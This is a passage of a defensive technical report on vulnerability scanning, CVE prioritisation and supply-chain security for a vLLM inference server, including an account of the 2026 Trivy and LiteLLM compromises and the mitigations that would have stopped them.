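Larson's proposal, which Python's developers accepted in April 2025, lets a wheel carry its own SBOM. Larson reported in *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?* that over 300 projects soon did so. Auditwheel, the tool that copies libraries into many wheels, can now write the SBOM automatically, but it lists only libraries that came from distribution packages, and fewer than half of the 1,878 packages use Auditwheel.

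Copied source code is just as hard to detect, because when a developer pastes another project's files into a package, the copy has no record of its own. Python's packaging tools include copies of their dependencies because they have to work before any installer is available to fetch them. Programs that a Dockerfile downloads directly or compiles from source may also lack a record. Trivy can recognise such software only in some cases.

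For a GPU server, the most important gap in scanning is CUDA. Trivy skips packages from NVIDIA's repository because Ubuntu's advisories don't cover them, so a report with no findings is not evidence that those CUDA libraries are free of known vulnerabilities. PyTorch can also bring in CUDA libraries as Python packages. Trivy lists these, but it can report a flaw only if GitHub's database has an advisory for that package. An image scan can't check the GPU driver, because the driver is on the host. The company has to follow NVIDIA's security notices for both the CUDA libraries and the driver.

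Model files are a different problem because the danger is in their contents, which no advisory describes. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites CVE-2025-32434, a critical flaw in PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1 that let a malicious weights file run code even when it was loaded in a way users had thought safe. A scanner can report the old PyTorch version, but it won't recognise the malicious file. In the example company's set-up, the weights are on a separate volume, so a scan of the image doesn't read them.

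Companies can test for some of these limits. *Phantom Dependencies* (Larson, 2025) suggests editing an SBOM to list an old package version with a known flaw, then scanning the SBOM again. If the scanner doesn't report the flaw, it probably has no usable advisories for that kind of package.

### False alarms

Many findings are correct about the package but irrelevant to the program because it never calls the flawed function. Zhou and colleagues checked 113 findings from Trivy and Grype by hand in 16 source-code projects and confirmed 9, so 92% were false alarms. In the four Python projects, they confirmed 4 of 28. One Ruby project accounted for ten of the false alarms because it used an old version of ActiveSupport, a large general-purpose library. Nearly all ten involved web attacks on parts of the library that the project never loaded.

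The 92% figure probably doesn't apply directly to a model server, because the sample was small and most of the projects were libraries or small tools. An inference server handles requests from strangers and uses more of its dependencies' web code. An update can also bring unused code into use, so a vulnerability that is a false alarm now may become a real risk later.

Reachability analysis is meant to remove these alarms automatically by tracing which functions a program can call. When Zhou and colleagues checked whether each project used the flawed functions, the 113 findings fell to 42, including all 9 confirmed ones. Alexopoulos and colleagues studied 3,831 packages that required a vulnerable version of another package and found that only 312 could reach the flawed function.

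The method is hard to apply widely because most advisories don't identify the flawed function in a machine-readable form. The Go vulnerability database is an exception, and Zhou and colleagues used it to automate the whole process, cutting 121 findings to 31. Python programs are harder to analyze because which function they call is often determined only at runtime. The analysis can miss such calls, so an "unreachable" result isn't proof of safety.

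VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) is a standard format for the advisories that publishers use to filter out irrelevant findings. Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX only passes on a conclusion, so somebody still has to do the analysis behind it.

Trivy's `--ignore-unfixed` option hides flaws that the distribution hasn't patched yet. This makes the report shorter and easier to act on, but the hidden flaws are still in the image. The company might want to know about one in a library that handles customers' requests, because it could block the dangerous requests at the reverse proxy until a patch is available.

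Searches for leaked passwords and keys produce even more false alarms. In the Docker Hub survey, the tool TruffleHog reported possible secrets in 76.9% of images. The researchers examined 1,100 of these reports by hand and found 3 plausible credentials. Most of the others were checksums and operating-system data.

### Dependencies of 52 open-source language models

Liu and colleagues looked for known vulnerabilities in the software published with language models. They collected the public code of 52 open-source models, mostly from an earlier review of research papers, and added popular ones such as Qwen. The code imported 482 different packages, 94 of which come with Python. Snyk's database listed 890 vulnerabilities in these packages.

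Thirty-three of the models had a file stating which package versions they needed. Twenty-five of those files (75.8%) allowed at least one version with a known vulnerability. The worst case was Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, where 18 of the 22 version requirements included a vulnerable version.

The 75.8% figure needs careful interpretation. A vulnerable version appeared in 19.8% of the requirements that named one exact version and in 28.5% of those that gave a range. An installer normally picks the newest version that a range allows, which may already have the fix.

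The study also found a median of 56.2 months between the release of the first affected version and the disclosure of a vulnerability, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. TensorFlow, Django and Ansible accounted for 71% of the vulnerabilities, so the median largely describes those three. vLLM is built on PyTorch and needs none of them. Even so, when disclosure takes several years, software often passes a scan because researchers haven't yet found its flaws.

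Liu and colleagues counted a model as affected if its file allowed a vulnerable version, even if the model's code never used the flawed function. They did not test whether an attacker could exploit any of the flaws. Much of the code was written for research, and the average repository dates from 2021. The study is better evidence of poor maintenance than of how many model servers an attacker could break into. Only 9 of the 52 projects had accepted a code change that fixed a vulnerability. When projects did update a vulnerable package, half of the updates came within 11 days of the fixed version's release.

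### When to scan

A scan during the build catches known flaws before the image reaches a server. The build system can automatically reject an image if the scan finds, for example, a critical vulnerability with an available fix. A company that also rejected every image with a flaw that has no fix yet could not deploy other security fixes while it waited. In Liu and colleagues' data, 28% of vulnerabilities received a fix only after disclosure, with a median wait of 25 days. The build should also pin the scanner to an exact version, since attackers have compromised Trivy itself.

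New advisories keep appearing for an unchanged image, so the company should also scan the images in its registry every day. Scanning takes little compute. In the Docker Hub survey, running six scanners on one image took a median of 117 seconds on ordinary machines without GPUs.

A registry scan doesn't show which images the pods are still running, so the company needs to scan the cluster as well. Trivy can scan a whole Kubernetes cluster or a running host. A host scan covers Ubuntu's kernel packages but not a GPU driver from NVIDIA's repository.

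For daily checks, scanning a stored SBOM is quicker than scanning the image itself, but the results can differ. Churakova and colleagues compared each scanner's findings for an image with its findings for an SBOM it had made from that image. The overlap was only 0.551 for Trivy and 0.589 for Grype. The company can use SBOMs to check within minutes whether any of its images contain a newly disclosed flaw, but it should keep scanning the images as well.

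## Deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first

VulnCheck, which tracks vulnerabilities, had counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, about twice the 48,150 for all of 2025. In February, forecasters at FIRST, an international association of security teams, had expected closer to 60,000 for the year, according to Computer Weekly. Corgea, a security company, lists 100 advisories for vLLM alone. Somebody at the example company has to decide which findings to fix this week and which can wait.

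VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes "a majority" of the new CVEs to people using AI to search for flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes, such as organisations clearing backlogs and researchers examining open-source projects that nobody had checked closely before. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a powerful model to secure their software, accounts for only 442 of the year's CVEs.

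Evidence of attacks exists for only a small share of these flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's own analysis, identified 495 vulnerabilities for which the first such evidence appeared in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period. The percentage is rough because many of the 495 were older flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, deliberately does not calculate such a percentage, because more organisations can now issue CVEs, which raises the number of CVEs but not the number of attacks.

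Google Threat Intelligence Group published its own count in September, in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, *Google*, 2026). Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities over those eight months, against 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 210, two-thirds more than in 2025. Google's totals are much lower than VulnCheck's, probably because they use different criteria, but both suggest that attacks are growing more slowly than disclosures. Flaws found with AI don't seem more dangerous than others. Garrity found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%.

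### What each signal measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. A scorer answers eight questions about the flaw, and each answer has a fixed value. In version 3.1, if the damage stays within the part of the system that has the flaw, the score is the sum of two numbers, rounded up to one decimal place:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
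- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each scored 0.56 if high. The other letters stand for the attack vector, the attack's complexity, the privileges it requires and whether it needs another user to do something.

CVE-2023-48022 is a flaw in Ray, which vLLM can use to run a model across several machines. The flaw lets a remote attacker run any code. The potential losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all high, so the impact is 5.87. The attack works over a network, is simple, and needs neither an account nor anyone's help, so exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to a score of 9.8. The score doesn't include whether attackers use the flaw or whether a particular company's Ray server is open to them.

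The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST maintains, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In late October 2026 the Ray flaw's estimate was 84%, according to GCVE (2023), a public vulnerability database. Most flaws score far lower. CVE-2025-66448, which lets a malicious model configuration run code in vLLM, had an estimate of 0.66% that month in GCVE (2025), and about half of all CVEs had lower estimates.

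Small probabilities add up across many findings. If a company had 100 findings at 0.66% each, and they were independent, there would be a 48% chance that attackers would use at least one of them within 30 days. But EPSS covers attacks anywhere in the world, so it doesn't measure how likely the company is to be a target or how much damage an attack would do.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has kept a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) since 2021. A listing is strong evidence that attackers use a flaw, but many exploited flaws are missing. In the first half of 2026, Garrity's team saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against VulnCheck's decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. Two of the missing flaws were in LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, where intruders stole credentials and installed cryptocurrency miners. VulnCheck sells exploitation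 data, so it has an interest in pointing out these gaps.

The Ray flaw is missing from CISA's catalogue too. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that monitors attacks, first recorded attempts to exploit it in April 2024 and was still recording them in late October 2026. Ray's developer, Anyscale, disputes that the flaw is a vulnerability, arguing that Ray is meant to run only inside a tightly controlled network.

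A public repository that claims to contain an exploit is a weaker reason to fix a vulnerability first than it seems, because some of these repositories contain no exploit code. VulnCheck's researchers review thousands of them, and *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that missing exploit code is the most common reason they reject one. It also reports that AI-written fakes are now common for well-known flaws.

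VEX statements and reachability analysis can rule findings out. A VEX statement covers only the products it names, so Red Hat's statements, which list 46 product entries as unaffected by the Ray flaw, don't apply to an image the example company built itself. Whether vulnerable code is reachable often depends on the model server's settings, such as which features the operator has turned on, so somebody has to check those too.

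### The change at the National Vulnerability Database

The US standards agency, NIST, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Its analysts used to try to add a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products to every CVE. They analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind (NIST, 2026). On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE.

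Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* reports that NIST now gives priority to three groups of flaws: those in CISA's catalogue, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in "critical software", which includes operating systems, hypervisors (the programs that run virtual machines) and container environments. Other CVEs still appear in the database, but NIST doesn't plan to analyse them soon. It has also moved its backlog of entries from before March 2026 to "Not Scheduled". Users can email NIST to request analysis of a particular CVE.

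The Linux kernel and container software remain priorities, but inference servers aren't on the list of critical software. NIST still analysed some vLLM flaws after the change. In June it took two days to add the affected versions to NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), and it took six days to add a score and versions to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026). The company can't count on NIST to do this for every vLLM flaw.

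A scanner that relies on the NVD's product lists can't detect a CVE that has no list, and its report doesn't show the gap. Trivy is less affected because it relies on Ubuntu's and GitHub's advisories instead. Rules based on severity can also fail: if the company's build system rejects images with a critical vulnerability, a flaw with no score will pass. Corgea's list gives the severity of some recent vLLM flaws as "unknown". It is safer to send findings without a score to an engineer.

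NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own score when the organisation that submitted a CVE has provided one. This removes a second opinion that sometimes differed from the first. According to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck* (2026), NIST and VulnCheck gave the same answer to 281 of 320 scoring questions across a sample of 40 CVEs.

### From signals to deadlines

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive of 10 June, combines several of these signals to set patch deadlines for US federal civilian agencies, but any organisation can use the method. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, requires matching rules from 7 December.

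The directive has four questions. Is the flaw in KEV? Is the affected system exposed, meaning that untrusted people can reach it over a public network? Can attackers automate the whole attack? Does a successful attack give them total control of the software (or all the information on the system), or only partial control? CISA publishes its answers to all of these except the one about exposure, which depends on the organisation. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* gives the deadline for each combination:

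| Attack | Not in KEV, not exposed | Not in KEV, exposed | In KEV, not exposed | In KEV, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not automatable, partial control | Next upgrade | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Automatable, partial control | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not automatable, total control | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and investigation |
| Automatable, total control | 60 days | 3 days | 3 days and investigation | 3 days and investigation |

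"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. The investigation is a check for signs of a break-in, since a patch doesn't remove attackers who are already inside.

These deadlines do not depend on CVSS scores, but gaps in KEV do affect them. CISA judged that attacks on the Ray flaw can be automated and give the attacker total control. With that rating and no KEV listing, the deadline for a Ray server inside a private network is 60 days. If CISA added the flaw to KEV, the deadline would be three days and an investigation would be required. A company can avoid this problem by also treating flaws in VulnCheck's free catalogue as exploited.

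### Five findings in one image

Suppose that the example company had put off upgrading vLLM and was still running version 0.14.0 in July 2026. A scan could have reported these five flaws, from highest to lowest severity:

- **CVE-2026-22778 (9.8).** A malformed image makes the server reveal memory addresses. Action1's *CVE-2026-22778* explains that an attacker can combine this leak with an overflow in an image decoder to take control of the server.
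- **CVE-2026-54232 (8.8).** While someone builds an image from vLLM's Dockerfile, an attacker's package can take the place of the intended one. The attacker's code then runs with root privileges during the build. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54232* notes that the flaw can't be used to attack a running server.
- **CVE-2026-54234 (7.5).** Certain sequences of requests crash the engine if it uses speculative decoding, in which the server drafts several tokens cheaply and then has the full model check them. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-54234* describes the fault.
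- **CVE-2026-41523 (7.5).** A malicious model can run code on the server, but only in Python's optimised mode. The developers wrote a security check as an `assert` statement, and Python skips those statements in that mode.
- **CVE-2026-44222 (6.5).** A text prompt can spell out the special markers that stand for an image or video. The server then looks for data that isn't there, and the worker crashes. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-44222* lists this flaw as affecting versions from 0.6.1 until the fix in 0.20.0.

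Suppose also that none of the five is in KEV. EPSS scores probably wouldn't separate them much either. Even CVE-2026-25960, a different vLLM flaw with a published attack method, scored only about 0.028%, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-25960*.

Exposure and reachability matter more. The company's customers send both text and images over the internet, so they can reach the image flaw and the text-prompt flaw. An API key wouldn't reliably keep strangers out, because version 0.14.0 also has the flaw that lets callers bypass the key. The company uses neither speculative decoding nor Python's optimised mode, so attackers can't currently exploit the two flaws that score 7.5. The build flaw doesn't threaten the running server, but the company rebuilds its container image every week, and each rebuild could install a hostile package.

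The company's engineers can answer CISA's questions from the descriptions and then adjust the deadlines for reachability:

| Finding | Order by severity | Deadline from CISA's method | Company's deadline | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image flaw (22778) | 1 | 3 days | 3 days | 1 |
| Build flaw (54232) | 2 | Next rebuild | Before the next rebuild starts | 2 |
| Text-prompt crash (44222) | 5 | 14 days | 14 days | 3 |
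| Speculative-decoding crash (54234) | 3 (tied) | 14 days | Next upgrade, or before turning the feature on | 4 |
| Malicious-model flaw (41523) | 3 (tied) | 14 days | Next upgrade | 5 |

The text-prompt crash moves ahead of two flaws with higher scores because any customer can cause it today. Its score may also be too low. The exploitability part is 2.8, which implies some obstacle, such as needing an account, but the description says the attacker needs no authentication. Without that obstacle, the formula gives an overall score of 7.5.

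Some deadlines depend on debatable answers. The text-prompt crash has a 14-day deadline only if attackers can automate it. CISA judged another vLLM crash, CVE-2025-62372 in GCVE (2025), not automatable, and the same answer here would extend the deadline to 60 days. The company might still prefer 14 days, since every crash interrupts the service for all its customers.

CISA's method allows the company to wait until the next rebuild to fix the build flaw, because builds run on an internal machine that isn't exposed and the attack depends on someone running a build. But the attack happens during the rebuild, so the company has to correct its Dockerfile first and check that its existing image doesn't already contain the wrong package.

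The company can fix the five flaws in two upgrades. Version 0.14.1 fixes the image flaw with a small change, so the company can install it within three days. Version 0.24.0 fixes all five but is a much larger upgrade, and the company then has the rest of the 14 days to test it.

A company that bought a maintained image would have fewer findings to rank. In November 2026, Chainguard listed six for its vLLM image. One, in the database library SQLite, was high severity, and none was in vLLM itself.

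### Fast patches and bad releases

Installing every release immediately has its own risks. A new version may be broken, as vLLM 0.20.0 was for some users, or attackers may have tampered with it, as they did with Trivy. If the company waits a few days, other users may discover the problem first.

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw within those few days. Google's researchers tracked CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI agent had discovered. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven days. The researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare patched and unpatched versions of a program and work out the flaw from the difference. Cornelißen cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that 88% of attacks with a public proof of concept began within 48 hours of its release.

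These cases are probably faster than average. Garrity found a median of 80 days between a CVE's publication and the first evidence of exploitation, down from 120 days in 2025. The true times may be shorter, because evidence can appear well after an attack begins.

Garrity's figures also show roughly how much faster patching helps. About 116 of the 495 newly exploited flaws (23%) showed evidence of attacks on or before the day of publication, and about 200 did within 31 days. A company that patched everything on the day of publication would have been in time for about 77% of the flaws, and one that took a month for about 60%. Most companies take longer than a month. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*, citing Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, reports that the median time to patch, previously 32 days, had risen, and that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability.

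The company can reasonably let routine updates wait about a week. Waiting is harder to justify for a flaw like the one in the image decoder, which strangers can reach and use to take control of the server. For an urgent fix, the company can limit the other risk by changing as little as possible. It can install 0.14.1 instead of the newest version, keep all other packages at the versions in its lock file, and try the new container image on one pod before replacing the rest.

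If the patched version fails its tests, the company can set the reverse proxy to reject images until it finds a solution. Under CISA's directive, agencies can also meet the three-day deadline by disabling the affected system or taking it off the internet (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*). For a flaw with no patch, such as one in LMCache, an add-on that stores KV caches, such measures are the only option.

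## When a scanner or a package is itself compromised

Scanning an image and installing an update both mean running someone else's code, often automatically. In March 2026, attackers took over Trivy's release process and used it to steal credentials from the build systems that ran the scanner. Five days later, they published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that passes applications' requests to different language models. LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got in with credentials stolen through Trivy.

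### How the attack spread

Trivy's developers build it with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's workflows (files of build instructions) on temporary machines. One workflow started whenever anyone proposed a change to Trivy, and it ran the proposed code with the project's privileges. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) describes how an attacker exploited this workflow on 27 February to steal the access token of aqua-bot, an automated account. At least 33 workflows across Aqua Security's projects relied on that token. Proulx's company, Boost Security, had identified the faulty workflow three months earlier.

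The break-in soon became obvious because the intruder made Trivy's repository private and deleted its releases from v0.27.0 to v0.69.1, as Sharma (2026) reports in *Trivy Compromised a Second Time*. Aqua Security disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time. The maintainers' advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (GitHub, 2026), explains that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to read the new credentials over the next few days. On 20 March, Proulx still considered it an open question how the attacker had regained access.

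At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attacker added the tag v0.69.4 to Trivy's repository. A Git tag is a movable name for a commit, a recorded state of the code identified by a hash. The new tag started Trivy's release workflow, in which the attacker had replaced the step that fetches the source code. The workflow downloaded malicious files, compiled them into Trivy and published the result through all the usual channels.

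The attacker also moved 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action`, a ready-made step that other projects use to run Trivy in their workflows. Proulx counts over 10,000 workflows that refer to it. Workflows that used one of the moved tags received malicious code even though nobody had edited those workflows. The code searched the build machine's memory and more than 50 file locations for passwords, cloud keys and Kubernetes tokens. It then ran the genuine scan, so the results looked normal.

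Aqua Security removed these versions, but on 22 March the attackers used separately stolen credentials to push two more malicious Trivy images straight to Docker Hub. The next victim was LiteLLM, whose build system had run a compromised copy of Trivy. On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7, and soon afterwards 1.82.8, to PyPI. OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) describes how the malware collected credentials and, in a Kubernetes cluster, created its own pod to stay in the cluster.

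| Malicious version | Available from (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| `trivy-action`, 76 tags | 19 March, about 17:43 | About 12 hours |
| `setup-trivy`, a related step, all 7 tags | 19 March, about 17:43 | About 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | About 3 hours |
| Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March, 15:43 | About 10 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March, 10:39 | 2 hours 32 minutes |

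Accounts disagree about how long the LiteLLM attack lasted. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* gives about five hours. The table uses the figure from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), because PyPI carried out the quarantine and received its first report of the malware 79 minutes after the upload. Users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates from LiteLLM's usual traffic that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest.

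The Trivy compromise has the identifier CVE-2026-33634. Tenable (2026) lists its CVSS score as 8.8 under version 3.1 and 9.4 under version 4.0, which also counts damage to other systems. The flaw is in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue.

### Why scanning didn't catch it

A scanner is a good target for attackers because it runs automatically in a build system, where it can often read valuable credentials. The example company's build system scans the vLLM image and then pushes it to the company's registry. Malicious code in the scanner could steal the registry password, which the attacker could then use to replace the image that serves customers.

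Vulnerability matching couldn't have caught either attack in time, because no advisory existed yet. OSV's advisory for LiteLLM appeared at 16:15 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload and about three hours after PyPI had quarantined the packages. The CVE for Trivy appeared four days after the malicious release. Before the advisories appeared, a malicious version could look safer in a scan than an older one with known flaws. The advisories are still useful for finding malicious copies left in images and caches.

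Monitoring network connections worked better. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells a tool that records which addresses each workflow normally contacts. It flagged the malicious Trivy step in several open-source projects because the step connected to an address that earlier runs had never used. Blocking unknown addresses would have closed the malware's main route for sending out stolen data. As a fallback, though, the malware could upload the data to a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account if it found a suitable token.

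### Keeping malicious versions out

The table shows which defences would have kept each malicious version from running at a company that used Trivy or LiteLLM.

| Defence | Moved `trivy-action` tags | Trivy 0.69.4 | Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | LiteLLM packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning actions to commits | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pinning packages by hash and images by digest | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
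| Waiting three days before using a release | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checking signatures | No | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Refusing unsigned images in the cluster | No | Probably not | Yes, in the cluster | No |

Pinning an action to its full commit hash keeps a workflow on the same code even if someone moves the tag, but that code can still fetch something that isn't pinned. Commits of `trivy-action` from before 9 April 2025 loaded `setup-trivy` by its tag, so they could still bring in the malware. A workflow that pinned the action correctly but set it to install the latest Trivy could also bring in the malware.

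A hash also guarantees only that the code is unchanged, so it gives no protection if the code was malicious from the start. The attacker's altered release workflow used a commit hash, which is normally good practice, but the hash pointed to an impostor commit. In another project, k8gb, an automatic update tool proposed replacing a pinned hash with the malicious commit's hash, and the workflow then ran that commit. Somebody has to check that a new hash belongs to a genuine release before accepting it.

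GitHub can also lock a release so that nobody can move its tag, and the maintainers credit this feature with protecting `trivy-action` 0.35.0, the only tag that was not poisoned. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) also gives another possible explanation, which is that this tag already pointed to the commit on which the attacker based the malicious commits. GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags too, possibly because the attacker locked them after moving them. The badge is therefore weaker evidence than a commit hash that the company has checked.

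For Python packages, the equivalent of a commit pin is a lock file that records a hash of each package file. The installer rejects any file with a different hash. Pinning only the version would have been enough against the LiteLLM attack, since the attackers published new versions and didn't change the old ones. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because its build used pinned dependencies. But attackers with a project's credentials could also have added a malicious file to an old release, and a version pin might not have blocked it. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) describes a change in July that closes most of this gap. Hashes still protect younger releases, which can accept new files. `pip freeze` records only versions, so its output can't replace a lock file with hashes.

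A waiting period helps when a company does want a newer version. The new Trivy and LiteLLM releases were all gone within about ten hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them. It wouldn't have helped with the moved tags, because they had the names of old releases. *pip v26.1 adds support for relative dependency cooldowns* (Larson, 2026) explains how to set such a delay in pip, and the installer uv has a similar option. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has waited three days by default since 14 July, according to *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (GitHub, 2026). It still proposes security updates immediately, which avoids most of the conflict with fast patching.

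GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 well-known attacks between 2018 and 2026, most of which a waiting period could have filtered out. A waiting period wouldn't stop a backdoor that stayed hidden for weeks. And if everybody waits, malware may go unnoticed. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM, and some of those users would have been waiting too. But security researchers also scan new packages on PyPI. When the attackers published malicious versions of another package, telnyx, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload.

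### Leaving nothing to steal

Other defences work even if a malicious scanner runs. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in LiteLLM's build system: it didn't pin Trivy, ran every step in a shared environment, and kept permanent publishing credentials in environment variables. The malicious scanner could therefore read the PyPI publishing password, which a scan doesn't need.

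Running the scanner without secrets would have stopped the attack from spreading from Trivy to LiteLLM. Sharma explains that on GitHub's machines, the malware could extract from memory only the secrets that a workflow explicitly used, plus a token that every workflow receives automatically. The example company can build its image in one job, scan it in a second job on a separate machine with no publishing or cloud credentials, and push it to the registry in a third. The scanning job's automatic token should be read-only. Keeping secrets away from the scanner is probably the most dependable of the defences, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a bad release. It works less well for a scanner that checks a whole Kubernetes cluster, which needs access to the cluster. The company should pin such a scanner by digest and give it only the permissions it needs.

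Short-lived credentials could have stopped the same step. With PyPI's Trusted Publishers, a build service proves its identity to PyPI and receives a token that soon expires, so an attacker who steals it during a scan can't save it for later. PyPI offers this for GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState, but not for CircleCI, which LiteLLM was using. LiteLLM has since adopted Trusted Publishers through GitHub Actions. The protection fails if the malware uses the token immediately, as it did in May when attackers took over the release process of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries.

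A company that ran one of the malicious versions has to assume that the attackers have every credential the build could reach. It should revoke all of them at the same time, which Aqua Security failed to do after the February break-in.

### When the signing pipeline is hijacked

A digital signature on an image shows who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Many projects now sign with Cosign, which can tie a signature to the build workflow instead of to a key the developers keep. Build provenance is a signed record of the source code, workflow and build service that produced a file.

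Trivy's *Signature Verification* tells users to check that an image's signature came from a workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository. That check would have rejected images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, which the attacker pushed to Docker Hub from outside GitHub. The maintainers list a signature for the malicious 0.69.4 image but none for the other two. The check would probably have accepted 0.69.4 because Trivy's own workflow built it.

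The release workflow also exposed a separate key that Aqua Security had used since 2019 to sign Trivy's RPM packages, which are for Red Hat and related Linux distributions. Proulx warned that the attacker could use this key to sign packages elsewhere. Until Aqua Security replaces the key and users stop trusting the old one, a valid signature from it is weak evidence that a package is genuine.

Users had no provenance records to check for LiteLLM's packages, because the project adopted Trusted Publishers, which supports such records, only after the attack. With those records, a rule requiring provenance from the project's normal workflow would have rejected the malicious packages, because the attackers uploaded them directly. LiteLLM has signed its Docker images since version 1.83.0-nightly.

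The TanStack attack shows that malware can carry accurate provenance. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious package files with valid provenance. According to SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for build systems, the attackers ran code through the same kind of faulty workflow as Trivy's and planted malicious files in a cache that the release workflow later used. Their code then took the release workflow's short-lived token from memory and published the packages. The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository and workflow, so a check for the expected builder would have passed.

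SLSA's level 2 requires a hosted build service and signed provenance. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing keys inaccessible to them, which would have stopped the poisoned cache. It probably wouldn't have stopped Trivy 0.69.4, because the attacker changed the build instructions, and an isolated build would still have followed them. Proulx recommends accepting only signed commits for releases, since both of the attacker's impostor commits were unsigned. That would have made the attack harder, but the stolen account may have had permission to turn the rule off.

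Rebuilding software independently removes the need to trust the original pipeline. Homebrew, a package manager popular on Macs, compiled version 0.69.4 from Trivy's source code and got a clean program, because the malicious files existed only inside the GitHub workflow. Rebuilding wouldn't help if an attacker had put the malware in the source code.

Kubernetes can enforce signature checks through admission control, which examines each new pod before the cluster accepts it. The example company can use this to refuse any image that lacks a signature from an approved workflow. This would have kept the unsigned Trivy images out of its cluster, but not out of its build system, because builds run before admission control does.

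Strict signature rules can also block good images. Attested Delivery's *Supply-Chain Hazards That Got Real in 2026* (2026) explains that registries store signatures separately from images, so a plain copy of an image to another registry omits its signatures. The company has to copy the signatures explicitly and check that they arrived before turning on the rule.

Admission control wouldn't have caught a malicious LiteLLM package inside the company's own image either. The company's build system would have installed the package, built the image and signed it as usual, and the cluster would have accepted the signature.

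## Vulnerable inference servers and the network rules around them

Correctly signed inference software can still let an attacker in. Several of the most serious flaws of 2025 and 2026 were in ports that customers never use, which model servers open so their own parts can exchange data. Network rules can keep outsiders away from such a port even before a patch exists, but they can't fix flaws in the port that customers use.

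### Why model servers open internal ports

vLLM receives customers' requests on port 8000, but it also opens sockets (endpoints for sending and receiving data) for traffic between its own processes. It assigns their port numbers dynamically, according to *Vllm sockets usecase (criu, k8s, checkpointing)*, a thread on vLLM's forum.

Larger installations need more ports. A model too big for one machine needs links between machines. Some operators use disaggregated serving, in which one group of GPUs processes the prompts and another generates the answers, so the engine must copy each prompt's KV cache from the first group to the second. Others run the KV-cache store LMCache as a separate server for several engines.

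Like PyTorch's messages, vLLM's other internal traffic relies on a private network for protection. The vLLM project describes all traffic between nodes as "insecure by default". vLLM's optional gRPC port, which is another way to send requests and control the engine, has no authentication or encryption either.

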